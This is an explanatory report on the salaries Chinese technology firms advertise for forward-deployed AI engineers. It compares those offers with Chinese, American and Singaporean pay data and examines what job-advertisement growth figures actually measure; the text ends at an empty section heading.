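# Chinese technology companies' pay offers to forward-deployed AI engineers

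## What was reported, and what is a forward-deployed engineer?

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works with a business customer, often on its premises, to build and install a system that fits the customer's operations. These systems now usually use artificial intelligence (AI). In Chinese the job is called 前线部署工程师 or 前沿部署工程师, roughly "front-line deployment engineer". On 25 October 2026 the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported that the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were advertising pay of up to about 1 million yuan (nearly $150,000) a year for FDEs.

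Newspapers in other countries soon retold the story, and the details below come from their summaries. The longest is *KI-Jobs in China*, in the German daily Berliner Zeitung. Two Vietnamese versions, Thanh Niên's *Lương khủng cho kỹ sư AI ở Trung Quốc* and Báo Mới's *Các 'ông lớn' công nghệ Trung Quốc treo gói lương*, agree with it on the employers and the pay. *China ofrece sueldos de un millón de yuanes*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives Tencent the pay range that the other three give ByteDance, and gives ByteDance a slightly higher one. It seems more likely that Xataka mixed up the figures than that the other three all made the same error, and the top offer is about a million yuan either way.

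### The evidence behind the story

The reported annual pay of nearly a million yuan comes from ByteDance's advertisements on Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment site. They offered forward-deployed engineers up to 65,000 yuan a month, with 15 monthly salaries a year, of which those beyond the twelfth are usually a bonus. That makes 975,000 yuan, or about $146,000; the $149,739 reported in Báo Mới is the value of a full million yuan. Tencent and Alibaba advertised lower monthly maximums, so the headline figure applies only to the top of ByteDance's range. The advertisements also don't prove that ByteDance has hired anyone for these posts, at that pay or any other.

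Besides the advertisements, Berliner Zeitung drew on a few interviews and a September study by Maimai, a Chinese career network similar to LinkedIn. Maimai found that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose 1,523% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. The newspaper cautions that Maimai counted only the advertisements it had recorded itself, and that the count doesn't show how many people were hired. George Wang, a personnel manager at a leading AI company in Beijing, told the newspaper that only a small part of the market pays as much as the high advertised salaries and that most such jobs pay considerably less. An engineer in Beijing, identified only as Su, said employers want someone who learns the needs of a new industry quickly, picks suitable AI tools and stays with the work until the customer is using the result. None of this material reports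 what any forward-deployed engineer has actually earned.

Alibaba, one of the employers in the story, also owns the South China Morning Post, which published it. The newspaper disclosed this in an April 2026 article on Alibaba's new technology committee, and its page on Qwen, Alibaba's AI assistant, carries the same disclosure. No sale has been reported since. A company that sells AI to businesses benefits when readers believe that businesses are rushing to buy it, and a story about million-yuan engineers encourages that belief. But the ownership gives little reason to doubt the facts, because the advertisements appeared on a public recruitment site, the highest offer came from a rival of Alibaba's, and the newspaper printed Wang's deflating remark. If ownership had any influence, it was most likely on the choice of subject.

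### The job, by way of an insurance claim

Berliner Zeitung illustrates the work with the example of an insurer that wants to automate claims handling. The insurer can start by renting a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, write, code and follow instructions. The seller measures use in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and typically bills for both input and output. The model can summarise a claimant's letter about a burst pipe for a small charge. But it cannot determine whether the claimant's policy covers burst pipes, because that information is in the insurer's own database. It also cannot pay the claimant, because payments go through the insurer's own software.

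The forward-deployed engineer builds the missing connections. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task of several steps. The insurer's agent might look up the policy, compare the claim with its terms, ask the claimant for a missing photograph and prepare a payment for a clerk to approve. Agents for consumers do simpler things. Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, has been testing an assistant in its payment app Alipay that can book a car, order coffee and, with the user's permission, buy mutual funds, according to The Standard's *Ant Group eyes AI agent update in Alipay*. Ant wrote the app that its assistant runs in, but the insurer's agent has to work with whatever software the insurer owns, some of it perhaps decades old, without breaking the rules on customers' personal data.

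A first version normally runs as a pilot, a limited trial before the customer relies on the system. The insurer might feed it a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes the staff already know. In production, the system does real work every day and its failures have consequences. An agent that gets nine claims in ten right may well impress the directors in a pilot, but at a thousand claims a day in production, it would mishandle a hundred of them daily. Somebody has to work out which claims should go to a clerk instead, how to notice when the agent goes wrong and who answers for its mistakes. Berliner Zeitung lists reliable daily operation among the engineer's responsibilities, along with choosing the model and connecting it to internal data.

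Forward-deployed engineers also work outside insurance. *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) describes engineers in Singapore who work inside banks, hospitals, ports or factories to build custom AI systems.

### How it differs from other AI jobs

None of this work improves the language model itself. Researchers do that by deciding what data a model learns from and how it learns, and their results reach every customer at once. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot recruit mainly to improve language models or to build products on top of them.

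The best researchers also earn more than forward-deployed engineers. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, the recruiter Max Xiao describes packages worth 3 million yuan for some new PhDs, though these include shares or options and most graduates get far less. ByteDance's cloud business advertised in late 2025 for a senior expert to lead its humanoid robot development, at 95,000 to 120,000 yuan a month, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches high-paying recruitment for humanoid robotics expert* (2025). The upper figure is nearly twice the ceiling for a forward-deployed engineer. So a forward-deployed engineer offered a million yuan is not near the top of the pay scale in Chinese AI.

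A forward-deployed engineer's job is closer to that of a programmer on an ordinary software product, since both consist largely of writing code around a model that somebody else trained. They differ in how many customers the code has to suit. DeepSeek, for instance, advertised for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" to work on the software around a model that lets it use tools, and that engineer builds for everyone who will use the product. A forward-deployed engineer takes a general product of this kind and fits it to one customer's records, rules and habits. Paul Farnsworth, president of the American technology careers site Dice, told Fortune (2026) that companies struggle to turn powerful models into "something that actually works inside of their business", because the models first have to connect with private data, existing systems and particular ways of working. Caixin Global's *China's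 AI Boom Creates Demand for a New Kind of Engineer* (2026) reports that executives at Palantir, the American data-analysis company where the title began, similarly described the role as building a platform that adjusts to each client's needs rather than a standalone product.

Forward-deployed engineers also differ in temperament. Wu Mingze, a 25-year-old self-employed forward-deployed engineer in Shenzhen, told Caixin Global that traditional research and development engineers often prefer dealing with machines to people. Wu values the ability to explain things and break down problems more than the ability to code.

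Chinese companies are hiring more widely for all kinds of applied AI work. China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026) cites an industry report that recruitment is moving from model training and core research toward application development. In August, ByteDance opened graduate posts for AI agent developers for the first time, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt*. However, a rise in applied AI jobs is not the same as a rise in forward-deployed ones, because an agent developer may never work in a customer's office.

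### A loose title

Caixin Global reports that employers in China have no standard hiring criteria for forward-deployed engineers (FDEs), and that different industries define the role differently, somewhere between technology, product, business and delivery. Wu's clients are small companies that cannot afford the technology giants. For one of them, a logistics firm, Wu has built AI into routine tasks such as copying data. Much of the selling happens over business dinners. Ram, another engineer Caixin Global describes, works at a consumer brand and serves only its own business departments. Ram moved into the role from an ordinary IT job and now uses AI to reduce the time it takes to write market reports. In Ram's view, the "D" in FDE stands for deployment, not development, and communication is the most important skill. Palantir asks for a command of both the business and the algorithms.

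One job advertised by ByteDance combines pre-sales work with what the company calls forward-deployed engineering. The job is at BytePlus, the arm that sells ByteDance's cloud and AI products to businesses outside China. The pre-sales half involves finding customers with the sales team, writing proposals and lists of components, building demonstrations, and training the customer's staff. In the forward-deployed half, the engineer advises the most important customers on where AI could help, draws up a plan for introducing it, and builds a demonstration inside the customer's own systems. The engineer also looks for needs that many customers share and builds prototypes that ByteDance could offer across an industry.

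ByteDance asks applicants for hands-on experience in building agents, including ways to observe what an agent is doing. But its list of forward-deployed duties goes no further than a demonstration or prototype. It omits keeping an agent working in production, which Berliner Zeitung treats as part of the job. One overseas vacancy doesn't establish what ByteDance's engineers do in China, but it makes it risky to assume that two advertisements with the same title describe the same work. The titles in the newspaper's story also varied. Thanh Niên describes the Tencent posts as related to forward-deployed engineering and the Alibaba posts as jobs for deployment engineers.

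### The employers

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba grew large by serving consumers, ByteDance with the video apps TikTok and Douyin, Tencent with the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba with online shopping. Forward-deployed engineers serve other businesses, which each company sells to through a separate cloud unit. These units rent out computing power and software over the internet, and they now offer language models too.

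At ByteDance the unit is Volcano Engine, which TechNode describes as the company's cloud and AI services platform. At Tencent it is Tencent Cloud, whose products include a platform for developing agents. Thanh Niên reports that this year Tencent Cloud introduced a certificate in forward-deployed engineering for engineers and developers at the partner companies that work on that platform. Some of the people who install Tencent's AI for customers therefore probably work for other firms, so Tencent's advertised pay would not apply to them.

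Alibaba Cloud sells more of the parts itself, combining chips from Alibaba's design unit T-Head with Alibaba's Qwen language models and cloud to provide AI services to outside customers. An insurer that uses a Qwen agent to process claims therefore also becomes a steady buyer of Alibaba's computing. For the quarter that ended in September 2026, Alibaba reported that cloud and computing revenue from external customers rose 64% from a year earlier, while total group revenue rose 10%.

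The fourth employer in the story is Ant Digital Technologies, the technology unit of Ant Group. It advertised for engineers who work directly with corporate customers, with pay starting at 40,000 yuan a month, a higher minimum than either ByteDance or Tencent offered.

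## How much do these jobs pay, and how many people earn that much?

Chinese employers usually advertise pay by the month, and the annual total depends on how many monthly salaries they pay per year. The table shows the ranges that both Berliner Zeitung and Thanh Niên took from the South China Morning Post. The last column has a figure only for ByteDance because the other ranges came without a stated number of salaries.

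| Employer | Advertised monthly pay (yuan) | Over 12 salaries (yuan a year) | Over 15 salaries (yuan a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 35,000–65,000 | 420,000–780,000 | 525,000–975,000 |
| Ant Digital Technologies | 40,000–60,000 | 480,000–720,000 | – |
| Tencent | 30,000–60,000 | 360,000–720,000 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | up to 50,000 | up to 600,000 | – |

The headline figure of 975,000 yuan, at the top right, is the top of ByteDance's advertised range. The bottom is 525,000 yuan, or about $79,000, so ByteDance could pay one engineer nearly twice as much as another and still stay within the range. Multiplying the other three companies' figures by 15 as well would be a guess, because Chinese employers differ in how many extra months' salary they pay.

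ByteDance's maximum may have been even higher. Xataka reports that ByteDance offered 35,000 to 70,000 yuan a month, with the same 15 salaries a year. Xataka seems to have mixed up the employers' ranges, but the 70,000 figure may be right, because People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, also reported it as ByteDance's maximum in June 2026. Fifteen salaries at that rate come to 1.05 million yuan a year.

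ByteDance has also advertised the job for less. In August the Chinese reporter 郑 (Zheng, 2026), in *月薪30~50k，大厂抢人，FDE成招聘市场新贵*, described a ByteDance vacancy for an "FDE expert" at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, again with 15 months' pay a year, or 450,000 to 750,000 yuan annually. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance had several vacancies at different levels, and that the million-yuan story was about one of the best paid.

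### What 15 salaries amount to

An engineer at the top of ByteDance's range would get 65,000 yuan a month, or 780,000 yuan over twelve months. The other three months' salary, worth 195,000 yuan, is usually a bonus, which companies in China typically pay once a year and which depends on how well the company and the employee have done. So a fifth of the 975,000 yuan is less certain than the rest. An engineer who earned only one extra month's salary would get 845,000 yuan for the year.

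Su Yu (a pseudonym), a forward-deployed engineer whom 郑 interviewed, said that customer satisfaction directly affects the performance rating and that there is little room for error. A programmer at headquarters can fix a weak feature in the next version, but Su's customers expect the problem to be solved on the spot.

The 975,000 yuan is all salary. The engineers might also get shares, but the newspaper accounts don't mention any for these posts. Some other large pay packages in Chinese AI, such as those for new PhDs described in Ginger River Review, are mostly not cash. An engineer can't spend options in a company that hasn't yet listed on a stock exchange, so a million yuan in salary is worth more in the short run than a million-yuan package that is only partly cash.

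Tax and social insurance take roughly 30% of the headline sum. China exempts the first 60,000 yuan of a year's employment income and taxes the rest in bands that rise from 3% to 45%. Employees also pay into pension, health and unemployment insurance and a housing fund, but these contributions stop rising once a salary passes about three times the local average wage. In Beijing they might come to 95,000 yuan a year for an engineer on 65,000 a month. The calculation then runs as follows:

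- taxable income: 975,000 − 60,000 − 95,000 = 820,000 yuan
- income tax on that amount: about 201,000 yuan
- money left: 975,000 − 95,000 − 201,000 = about 679,000 yuan

This estimate assumes no further deductions, such as those for children or a mortgage. A concession that taxes the annual bonus separately from monthly salary could raise the remainder to about 708,000 yuan.

### Comparison with Chinese incomes

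Báo Mới describes 975,000 yuan as more than 22 times the average income in China. Xataka calculates that 1 million yuan is between almost four and ten times the average. Both calculations are correct, but they use different official averages for 2025, which cover very different groups of people.

The multiple of 22 is based on disposable income per head, which was 43,377 yuan according to *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Disposable income is what remains after tax and social contributions, and it includes pensions and income from property as well as wages. The average counts everybody, including children and retired people, so a couple with one child and a single income of 130,131 yuan after tax would be exactly average. It also combines urban residents, who average 56,502 yuan, with rural residents, who average 24,456.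 The median, the income of the person in the middle, is lower than the national average, at 36,231 yuan according to figures published by China's State Council.

The offer looks smaller when compared with city incomes. In Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, disposable income per head was 80,017 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou's per capita disposable income tops 80,000 yuan in 2025* (2026). Wages made up 46,593 yuan of that. This figure is an average over all residents, including those who earn no wages, so the average worker earns a good deal more.

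The multiple of 22 also divides pay before tax by income after tax. With the 679,000 yuan the engineer might keep after tax, the multiple drops to about 16. Berliner Zeitung warned readers that the two amounts are not directly comparable.

Wage statistics make a better yardstick, since they count only people with jobs. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025* gives an average of 106,080 yuan for staff of larger companies in 16 industries. Like the advertised salaries, this is pay before tax, and it includes the employee's own insurance contributions. It leaves out gains from company shares. The offer is about 9 times this average, but the average takes in hotel staff and factory workers as well as engineers. (Xataka's wording could give the impression that 106,080 yuan is the average for all staff of technology companies. In the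 larger firms of the information technology sector, that average is 242,019 yuan.)

The closest comparison is with professional and technical staff at larger information technology companies, who earned 275,504 yuan on average. The top offer is 3.5 times as much. A ByteDance engineer's colleagues probably earn more than this average, because it includes accountants and lawyers as well as programmers, and because it covers the whole country, while much of the hiring is in a few expensive cities. Across all industries, professional staff in the eastern provinces earn about 15% more than the national average for such staff.

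| Yardstick (2025) | Yuan a year | Top of ByteDance's range, 975,000 yuan | Bottom of the range, 525,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median disposable income per head | 36,231 | 26.9 times | 14.5 times |
| Average disposable income per head | 43,377 | 22.5 times | 12.1 times |
| The same, townspeople only | 56,502 | 17.3 times | 9.3 times |
| The same, Hangzhou | 80,017 | 12.2 times | 6.6 times |
| Average wage, larger companies | 106,080 | 9.2 times | 4.9 times |
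| Average wage, private IT companies in towns | 128,166 | 7.6 times | 4.1 times |
| Professional and technical staff, larger IT companies | 275,504 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Middle and senior managers, larger IT companies | 472,496 | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |

The multiples for 975,000 yuan overstate how well the job pays, because they compare the most that ByteDance might pay one person with the average for a whole group. The midpoint of ByteDance's range, 50,000 yuan a month or 750,000 a year, is still 2.7 times the average for IT professionals. It is also well above the average for managers in the same industry, which is unusual for a job that doesn't require managing anyone.

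### What most of the engineers earn

George Wang, a personnel manager, told the South China Morning Post that most such jobs pay much less than the advertised maximums, but he didn't say how much they pay. 郑's article gives figures for two engineers.

Lin Ze (also a pseudonym) had three years' experience as a back-end developer, programming the parts of a system that users don't see. In late 2025 Lin left a smaller technology company for a forward-deployed job at a leading cloud provider. The package is worth about 420,000 yuan a year, made up of basic salary, travel allowance, quarterly performance pay and a year-end bonus. Lin can count on taking home about 23,000 yuan a month, or 276,000 a year. The rest goes on deductions or arrives as allowances and bonuses.

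Lin earns about 40% more than back-end developers with similar experience, who average around 300,000 yuan. Some of the difference is compensation for travel. Lin spends more than 20 days in most months at customers' sites and said the travel allowance mostly goes on the extra cost of living away from home. After two successful projects, Lin expects a rise that will take the package above 500,000 yuan.

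Su Yu, the engineer whose rating depends on customer satisfaction, started in 2022 at about 280,000 yuan a year. At the time, only a few foreign companies in China were recruiting for the role. Su now leads a team that handles several projects and has a package of 780,000 yuan, including share options and project bonuses. That equals twelve months of ByteDance's highest monthly salary, which doesn't include options or bonuses. So Su still earns less than the headline figure after four years in the job, which is a long time in such a new occupation. 郑 writes that most forward-deployed engineers at the large Chinese technology companies have two to five years' experience as programmers, so Lin and Su are fairly ordinary in that respect.

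These amounts come from only two people describing their own pay, but a recruiter's estimate is similar. Max Xiao, the recruiter quoted in Ginger River Review, told a Chinese podcast that the great majority of people in the field may still get around 300,000 to 500,000 yuan a year in cash. His firm, TTC, has worked for more than 1,500 AI companies. He was talking about AI staff generally, not forward-deployed engineers. He also stressed that AI companies don't pay accountants or administrators much more than other companies do, because plenty of people can do those jobs.

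A typical salary near a million yuan is even harder to believe when compared with pay in other sought-after technical jobs. *IC Engineers, Cloud Architects Take Home China's Top Salaries, 51job Report Says* (Liu, 2026) reports that the recruitment company 51job ranks chip designers among the best-paid workers in China, with average pay of 400,591 yuan a year in the largest cities and 350,132 elsewhere. If forward-deployed engineers usually earned 975,000 yuan, they would earn well over twice as much as chip designers, and recruiters such as Wang and Xiao would surely have noticed.

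However, newly advertised AI jobs on the career network Maimai averaged 63,160 yuan a month in the first seven months of 2026, according to iFeng's *AI能力正成为职场硬通货* (2026) and Caixin's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026). That is about 758,000 yuan over twelve months. On this evidence, ByteDance's maximum of 65,000 yuan a month is barely above average for an AI job, and the middle of its range is below average.

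Maimai's advertisements, however, are a poor guide to ordinary pay. Between January and April, all the new jobs it recorded in internet and other "new economy" companies, AI or not, averaged 49,608 yuan a month, according to etnet's *脈脈：前四月AI領域崗位量增8.7倍，AI科學家月薪逾13萬領跑春招* (2026). That is about 595,000 yuan a year, more than twice the official figure for IT professionals at larger companies. Either employers use Maimai mainly for their better-paid vacancies or they advertise more than they end up paying, and quite possibly both. The AI average also includes some very highly paid roles, such as AI scientists and heads of AI, who averaged 132,796 yuan a month, and algorithm researchers, who averaged 74,441.

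ByteDance's offer is not exceptional among advertised AI jobs, according to Maimai's figures. AI jobs in operations, the day-to-day running of a product or service, averaged 48,120 yuan a month, close to the middle of ByteDance's range for forward-deployed engineers. AI sales jobs averaged 42,817 yuan.

Nobody seems to have counted how many forward-deployed engineers in China earn a million yuan, and the closest estimate is Wang's "small part of the market". Pay of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan looks typical for someone with a few years' experience at a well-known company, and perhaps 800,000 for a team leader. Smaller employers probably pay less. Experienced candidates are scarce, so most employers look for people with closely matching skills rather than experience in the job, according to Sun Jiaxin, a headhunter at Robert Walters quoted by Caixin Global. Recruits without that experience will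 find it harder to bargain for the top of a range.

### Pay in the United States and Singapore

American employers advertise much higher pay for the same title. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, cites a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 from the labour-market data company Lightcast. The top of ByteDance's range is $146,000. China has no published median for forward-deployed engineers, but Lin Ze's package converts to about $63,000, a third of the American median. These conversions use market exchange rates. Rent, food and services generally cost less in China, so the difference in living standards is smaller than the difference in dollars.

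Some forward-deployed jobs at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, pay up to $400,000, which is 2.7 times ByteDance's maximum.

Total pay in the United States is higher than advertised salary because it normally includes bonuses and shares. The pay-comparison site Levels.fyi estimates that median total pay for forward-deployed engineers is $225,000, according to IT Brew, an American technology news site. The comparable Chinese figure is a whole package, such as Lin's or Su's, rather than an advertised monthly salary.

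IT Brew also reports much higher pay, from $586,000 to $1.45 million a year, for what the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers calls "elite" engineers. The firm uses the term for people who bring an employer more than $10 million in returns, often after working at Palantir, Anthropic or a similar company. It estimates that about 2,000 (12%) of the 17,000 forward-deployed engineers in the United States qualify. *Companies Are Paying Up to $1.45 Million for This In-Demand Job* (Shibu, 2026) reports that bonuses and shares make up 52% to 66% of their pay. On a package of $586,000, that leaves a salary of roughly $200,000 to $280,000, which is still above the median of $188,000 but much closer to it.

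These elite figures deserve more suspicion than the medians, because Christian & Timbers recruits such people for a living and benefits if employers believe that good ones cost a million dollars. The definition also guarantees a high number, because anyone who reliably earns a company $10 million can ask for a large share of it. The gap between $1.45 million and ByteDance's $146,000 doesn't show that American engineers earn ten times as much, since the first figure is a recruiter's estimate of pay, including stock, for the top of a selected group, while the second is the salary offered for a vacancy.

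Pay for the same title varies even more in Singapore. The recruitment agency Randstad puts a mid-career forward-deployed engineer's pay at S$120,000 or more a year, according to AsiaOne. S$120,000 is a little under US$100,000 and falls within ByteDance's range. The American cloud company Databricks advertised one such job at S$20,700 or more a month, or about S$248,000 a year. Singtel, a Singaporean telecommunications company, advertised from S$5,000 a month, or S$60,000 a year. Databricks's engineers work for its business customers, while Singtel's have so far built human resources and marketing tools for Singtel itself. Databricks's minimum is about four times Singtel's, a much wider gap than any among the four Chinese employers. However, those four are all large technology groups or their affiliates, and pay would probably vary more in a Chinese sample that included more ordinary companies.

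The premium for forward-deployed work is similar in the three countries. In the United States, it is around 30% over Lightcast's median of about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. In Singapore, Randstad's minimum for a forward-deployed engineer is 120,000, a third more than its 90,000 minimum for a traditional software engineer, although the 120,000 is for people in mid-career and the 90,000 may include beginners. Lin's 40% in China is one person's experience and includes the travel allowance. A premium of about a third is a good reason for a programmer to change jobs, but it is far smaller than the multiples in the headlines.

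## How fast is demand growing, and what do the job counts measure?

Maimai found that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers in the "new economy", meaning the internet, cloud computing, AI and similar industries, rose sharply between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, puts the rise at 1,522.73%, the largest for any technical AI job. Advertisements for AI jobs of every kind rose 789.47%.

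Between 2025 and 2026, advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose 1,522.73%, to 16.2 times their earlier number, while AI job advertisements overall rose 789.47%, to 8.9 times theirs. Forward-deployed engineers' share of AI advertisements was therefore about 1.8 times as large in 2026 as in 2025. Most of the sixteenfold rise reflects the general growth in AI hiring.

Maimai sorts advertisements for AI jobs into three groups: application development (60.97%), basic technology (24.55%), and jobs that use AI to make a business more efficient (14.48%). (Berliner Zeitung presented the first two as shares of technical jobs, but the three add up to 100%, so they are shares of all AI jobs.) Within application development, employers advertised most for agent developers, so the forward-deployed engineer, though the fastest-growing technical job, is not the most common. ByteDance placed the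 most AI advertisements, ahead of the social media company Xiaohongshu, Ant Group and Tencent. That ranking covers all AI jobs, so a different company may want the most forward-deployed engineers.

Two other studies also point to a shift toward applications. Tsinghua University and the recruitment site Liepin found that basic algorithms and models fell from about 50% of demand for AI labour in 2022 to 20%, according to 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026). In a 51job survey of 6,352 companies, application developers made up 53.9% of openings, according to Global Times' *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*.

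### A small starting number

National Business Daily doesn't give an absolute number of job ads for forward-deployed engineers. The nearest figure covers all AI jobs a year earlier. Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 companies had posted 72,000 AI openings on Maimai as of July 2025.

Maimai probably calculated these percentages from index values of two or three digits, not from counts of advertisements. The 1,522.73% increase is exactly the rise from 22 to 357, and the 789.47% increase for all AI jobs is exactly the rise from 19 to 169. But 19 can't be a count of advertisements on a site that had 72,000 AI openings, and Maimai has expressed recruitment as an index before (ByteDance scored 29.83 in 2025). If the starting value of 22 was rounded, the true rise could be anything from about 1,480% to 1,560%, so the decimals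 would mean very little.

The starting number was surely small, though. Sun Jiaxin, the headhunter at Robert Walters, told Caixin Global that demand for forward-deployed engineers first appeared in the second half of 2025. Maimai's comparison period ended in July 2025, so Maimai measured growth from a time when Chinese employers had hardly begun to use the title.

In an invented example, a site carried 20 advertisements for forward-deployed engineers in early 2025 and 325 a year later, while advertisements for ordinary programmers rose from 20,000 to 30,000. Advertisements for forward-deployed engineers grew by 1,525%, an increase of 305, and those for programmers grew by 50%, an increase of 10,000. Now suppose that 120 of the 325 were for jobs that employers used to call "implementation engineer", and another 60 repeated a vacancy already on the site. Excluding both groups leaves 145. Demand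 would still have grown very fast, but to about seven times its original level instead of 16 times.

Growth rates measured from a small base also fluctuate from month to month. In India, the recruitment site Indeed recorded nearly 19 times as many advertisements for forward-deployed engineers in June 2026 as in June 2025, according to People Matters' *Demand for forward deployed engineers jumps 19-fold in India* (2026). By August, the year-on-year multiple was a little over six.

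The biggest increase in demand in China may have come after Maimai's count ended. A Liepin study described in 都市快报's *有杭州企业开出96万元年薪 招聘的FDE是啥？* (2026) found that demand for forward-deployed engineers was 237% higher in June than in May. August alone brought nearly as many vacancies as the whole first half of the year, or about six times the monthly average for January to June. Liepin put the average pay at 408,000 yuan a year.

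### What an advertisement leaves out

Maimai's own rankings show how much advertisements and hires can differ. Xiaohongshu came second in new AI advertisements but only fifth in net inflow of AI staff (the number who joined minus the number who left). Alibaba wasn't among the top four advertisers but came second in net inflow. An employer may advertise a post for months without finding anyone suitable, or fill it through a recommendation before many people have seen the advertisement.

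Duplicate advertisements push the counts up. An employer can advertise the same vacancy on Boss Zhipin, Liepin, Maimai and its own website, repeat it for several cities, and post it again when the first advertisement ages. Headhunters may advertise it too. But one advertisement can also cover several jobs, since a company that wants ten engineers with the same skills needs only one listing. It's hard to say which error is larger without knowing how a site treats repeats.

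Employers can also give existing jobs the new title. China has long had engineers who install software at customers' offices, and calling such a job "forward-deployed" may attract better applicants. Maimai put "on-site deployment engineers" in the same category as forward-deployed ones, so a switch between those two titles should not look like growth, provided Maimai grouped them the same way for 2025. A switch from "implementation engineer" or "solutions architect" would still add to the count. LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) reports that Palantir regards most imitations of the role as "a half measure".

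Relabelling may also affect the figures for AI jobs in general. According to etnet, AI jobs rose from 2.78% of Maimai's new-economy advertisements in the first four months of 2025 to 22.03% in the same months of 2026, while the total number of advertisements grew by 22.6%. For every 1,000 advertisements in 2025, 28 were for AI jobs and 972 for other jobs. A year later there were 1,226, of which 270 were for AI jobs and 956 for others. If employers had merely renamed old jobs, the other advertisements should have fallen by about as much as the AI ones rose, but they hardly fell. Hiring was recovering generally, though, so new ordinary vacancies could have replaced the renamed ones. The counts are consistent with both relabelling and new AI jobs, and the increase is probably a mixture of the two.

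Earlier figures strengthen the suspicion that the label "AI" has widened. Jiemian reports that Maimai's AI advertisements had already risen more than tenfold in the first seven months of 2025. Together with the 8.9-fold rise a year later, that would make about ninety times as many in two years, and it seems unlikely that the amount of AI work at Chinese companies grew that much. Maimai's figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Caixin Global's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) gives a rise of 544% for January to October, or 6.4 times as many, although it also reports that September alone was up more than elevenfold. Maimai may have changed its definition of an AI job between the two reports.

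### Other sites, other answers

Zhaopin, a large general recruitment site, found much slower growth. In the first half of 2026, its count of jobs in the AI industry rose by 10.6% and the number of companies recruiting there rose by 24.8%, according to a summary on the share-trading platform Webull (2026). Yet ECNS's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) reports that Zhaopin also recorded a 455% rise in AI-related advertisements in the three weeks after the Spring Festival holiday. The figures probably differ because the 10.6% covers jobs at AI companies, including sales and personnel, while the 455% covers AI-related advertisements from any employer. A bank advertising for an agent developer would then count only towards the second figure.

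No job site covers the whole country. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University, who studied about 40 million Chinese online job advertisements from January to April 2026, warn against treating such data as a measure of national employment. The sites cover office jobs and big cities better than manual jobs and small towns. That bias matters less for forward-deployed engineers, who mostly do office work, than for builders or drivers. But the advertisements can miss self-employed engineers such as Wu Mingze, who finds clients partly over business dinners.

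Job advertisements are a better guide to what employers want than to how many people they employ. Epoch AI read 1,604 of them from six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) and counted jobs by city using those open on 23 June 2026. If an advertisement named several cities, Epoch AI divided the job equally among them to avoid counting it twice. The descriptions showed that ByteDance still wanted engineers for Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese ones, but not how many of either it used.

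Epoch AI's average for the work experience Chinese employers ask for depends on how advertisements with no stated requirement are treated. It is 1.6 years if they count as zero and 3.4 years if they are left out. The American average is 5.5 years either way. The study is a poor guide to demand for forward-deployed engineers. Its count comes from one day, so it can't show growth. For ByteDance and Alibaba, the count concentrates on the research teams behind their models, Seed and Qwen, whereas much of the work for customers belongs to the cloud units.

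### The LinkedIn and Indeed figures

Two foreign statistics often appear in Chinese articles about the job. The first is LinkedIn's finding that demand for forward-deployed engineers rose 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, to about 9,000 openings. 虎嗅网's *月薪7万，招不到人？* (2026) correctly notes that this figure is worldwide, and the World Economic Forum (2026) also describes LinkedIn's report as covering the global labour market. LinkedIn closed its job-search app for mainland China in 2023, so its count probably includes few Chinese vacancies. A 42-fold rise to 9,000 implies only about 214 openings worldwide in 2023.

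The second statistic comes from Indeed. In an article about Silicon Valley, Mint (2026) reports that advertisements rose 729%, from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026. In an article about Chinese employers, 郑 cites the same numbers as evidence of the boom, though they don't measure demand in China.

The "643" and "5,330 postings" are probably points on an index rather than numbers of advertisements. Business Insider Japan's *ホワイトカラーの雇用が縮むなかでも採用が続く4つの職種。AI企業はライターに年収5000万円超を提示* (2026) reports that Indeed's level for April 2026 was 5,230% above that of January 2025, which gives exactly 5,330 if January 2025 is set at 100. If these are index points, the 729% growth would still be right, but the actual number of advertisements would be unknown.

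| Recruitment site | What it counted | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimai | Forward-deployed engineers, China | January–July 2025 to January–July 2026 | 16.2 |
| LinkedIn | Forward-deployed engineers, worldwide | 2023 to 2025 | 42 (about 6.5 a year) |
| Indeed | Forward-deployed engineers, probably United States | April 2025 to April 2026 | 8.3 |
| Indeed | Forward-deployed engineers, India | June 2025 to June 2026 | about 19 |
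| Maimai | All AI jobs in the new economy, China | January–July 2025 to January–July 2026 | 8.9 |
| Zhaopin | All jobs in the AI industry, China | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1.1 |

LinkedIn's 42-fold growth covers two years, which at a steady pace is about 6.5-fold a year, well below Maimai's 16.2-fold. The title therefore appears to have spread faster in China, where it arrived later. All four counts of forward-deployed engineers show that demand has multiplied, but none reliably measures how many such jobs exist.

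### Too many applicants and too few

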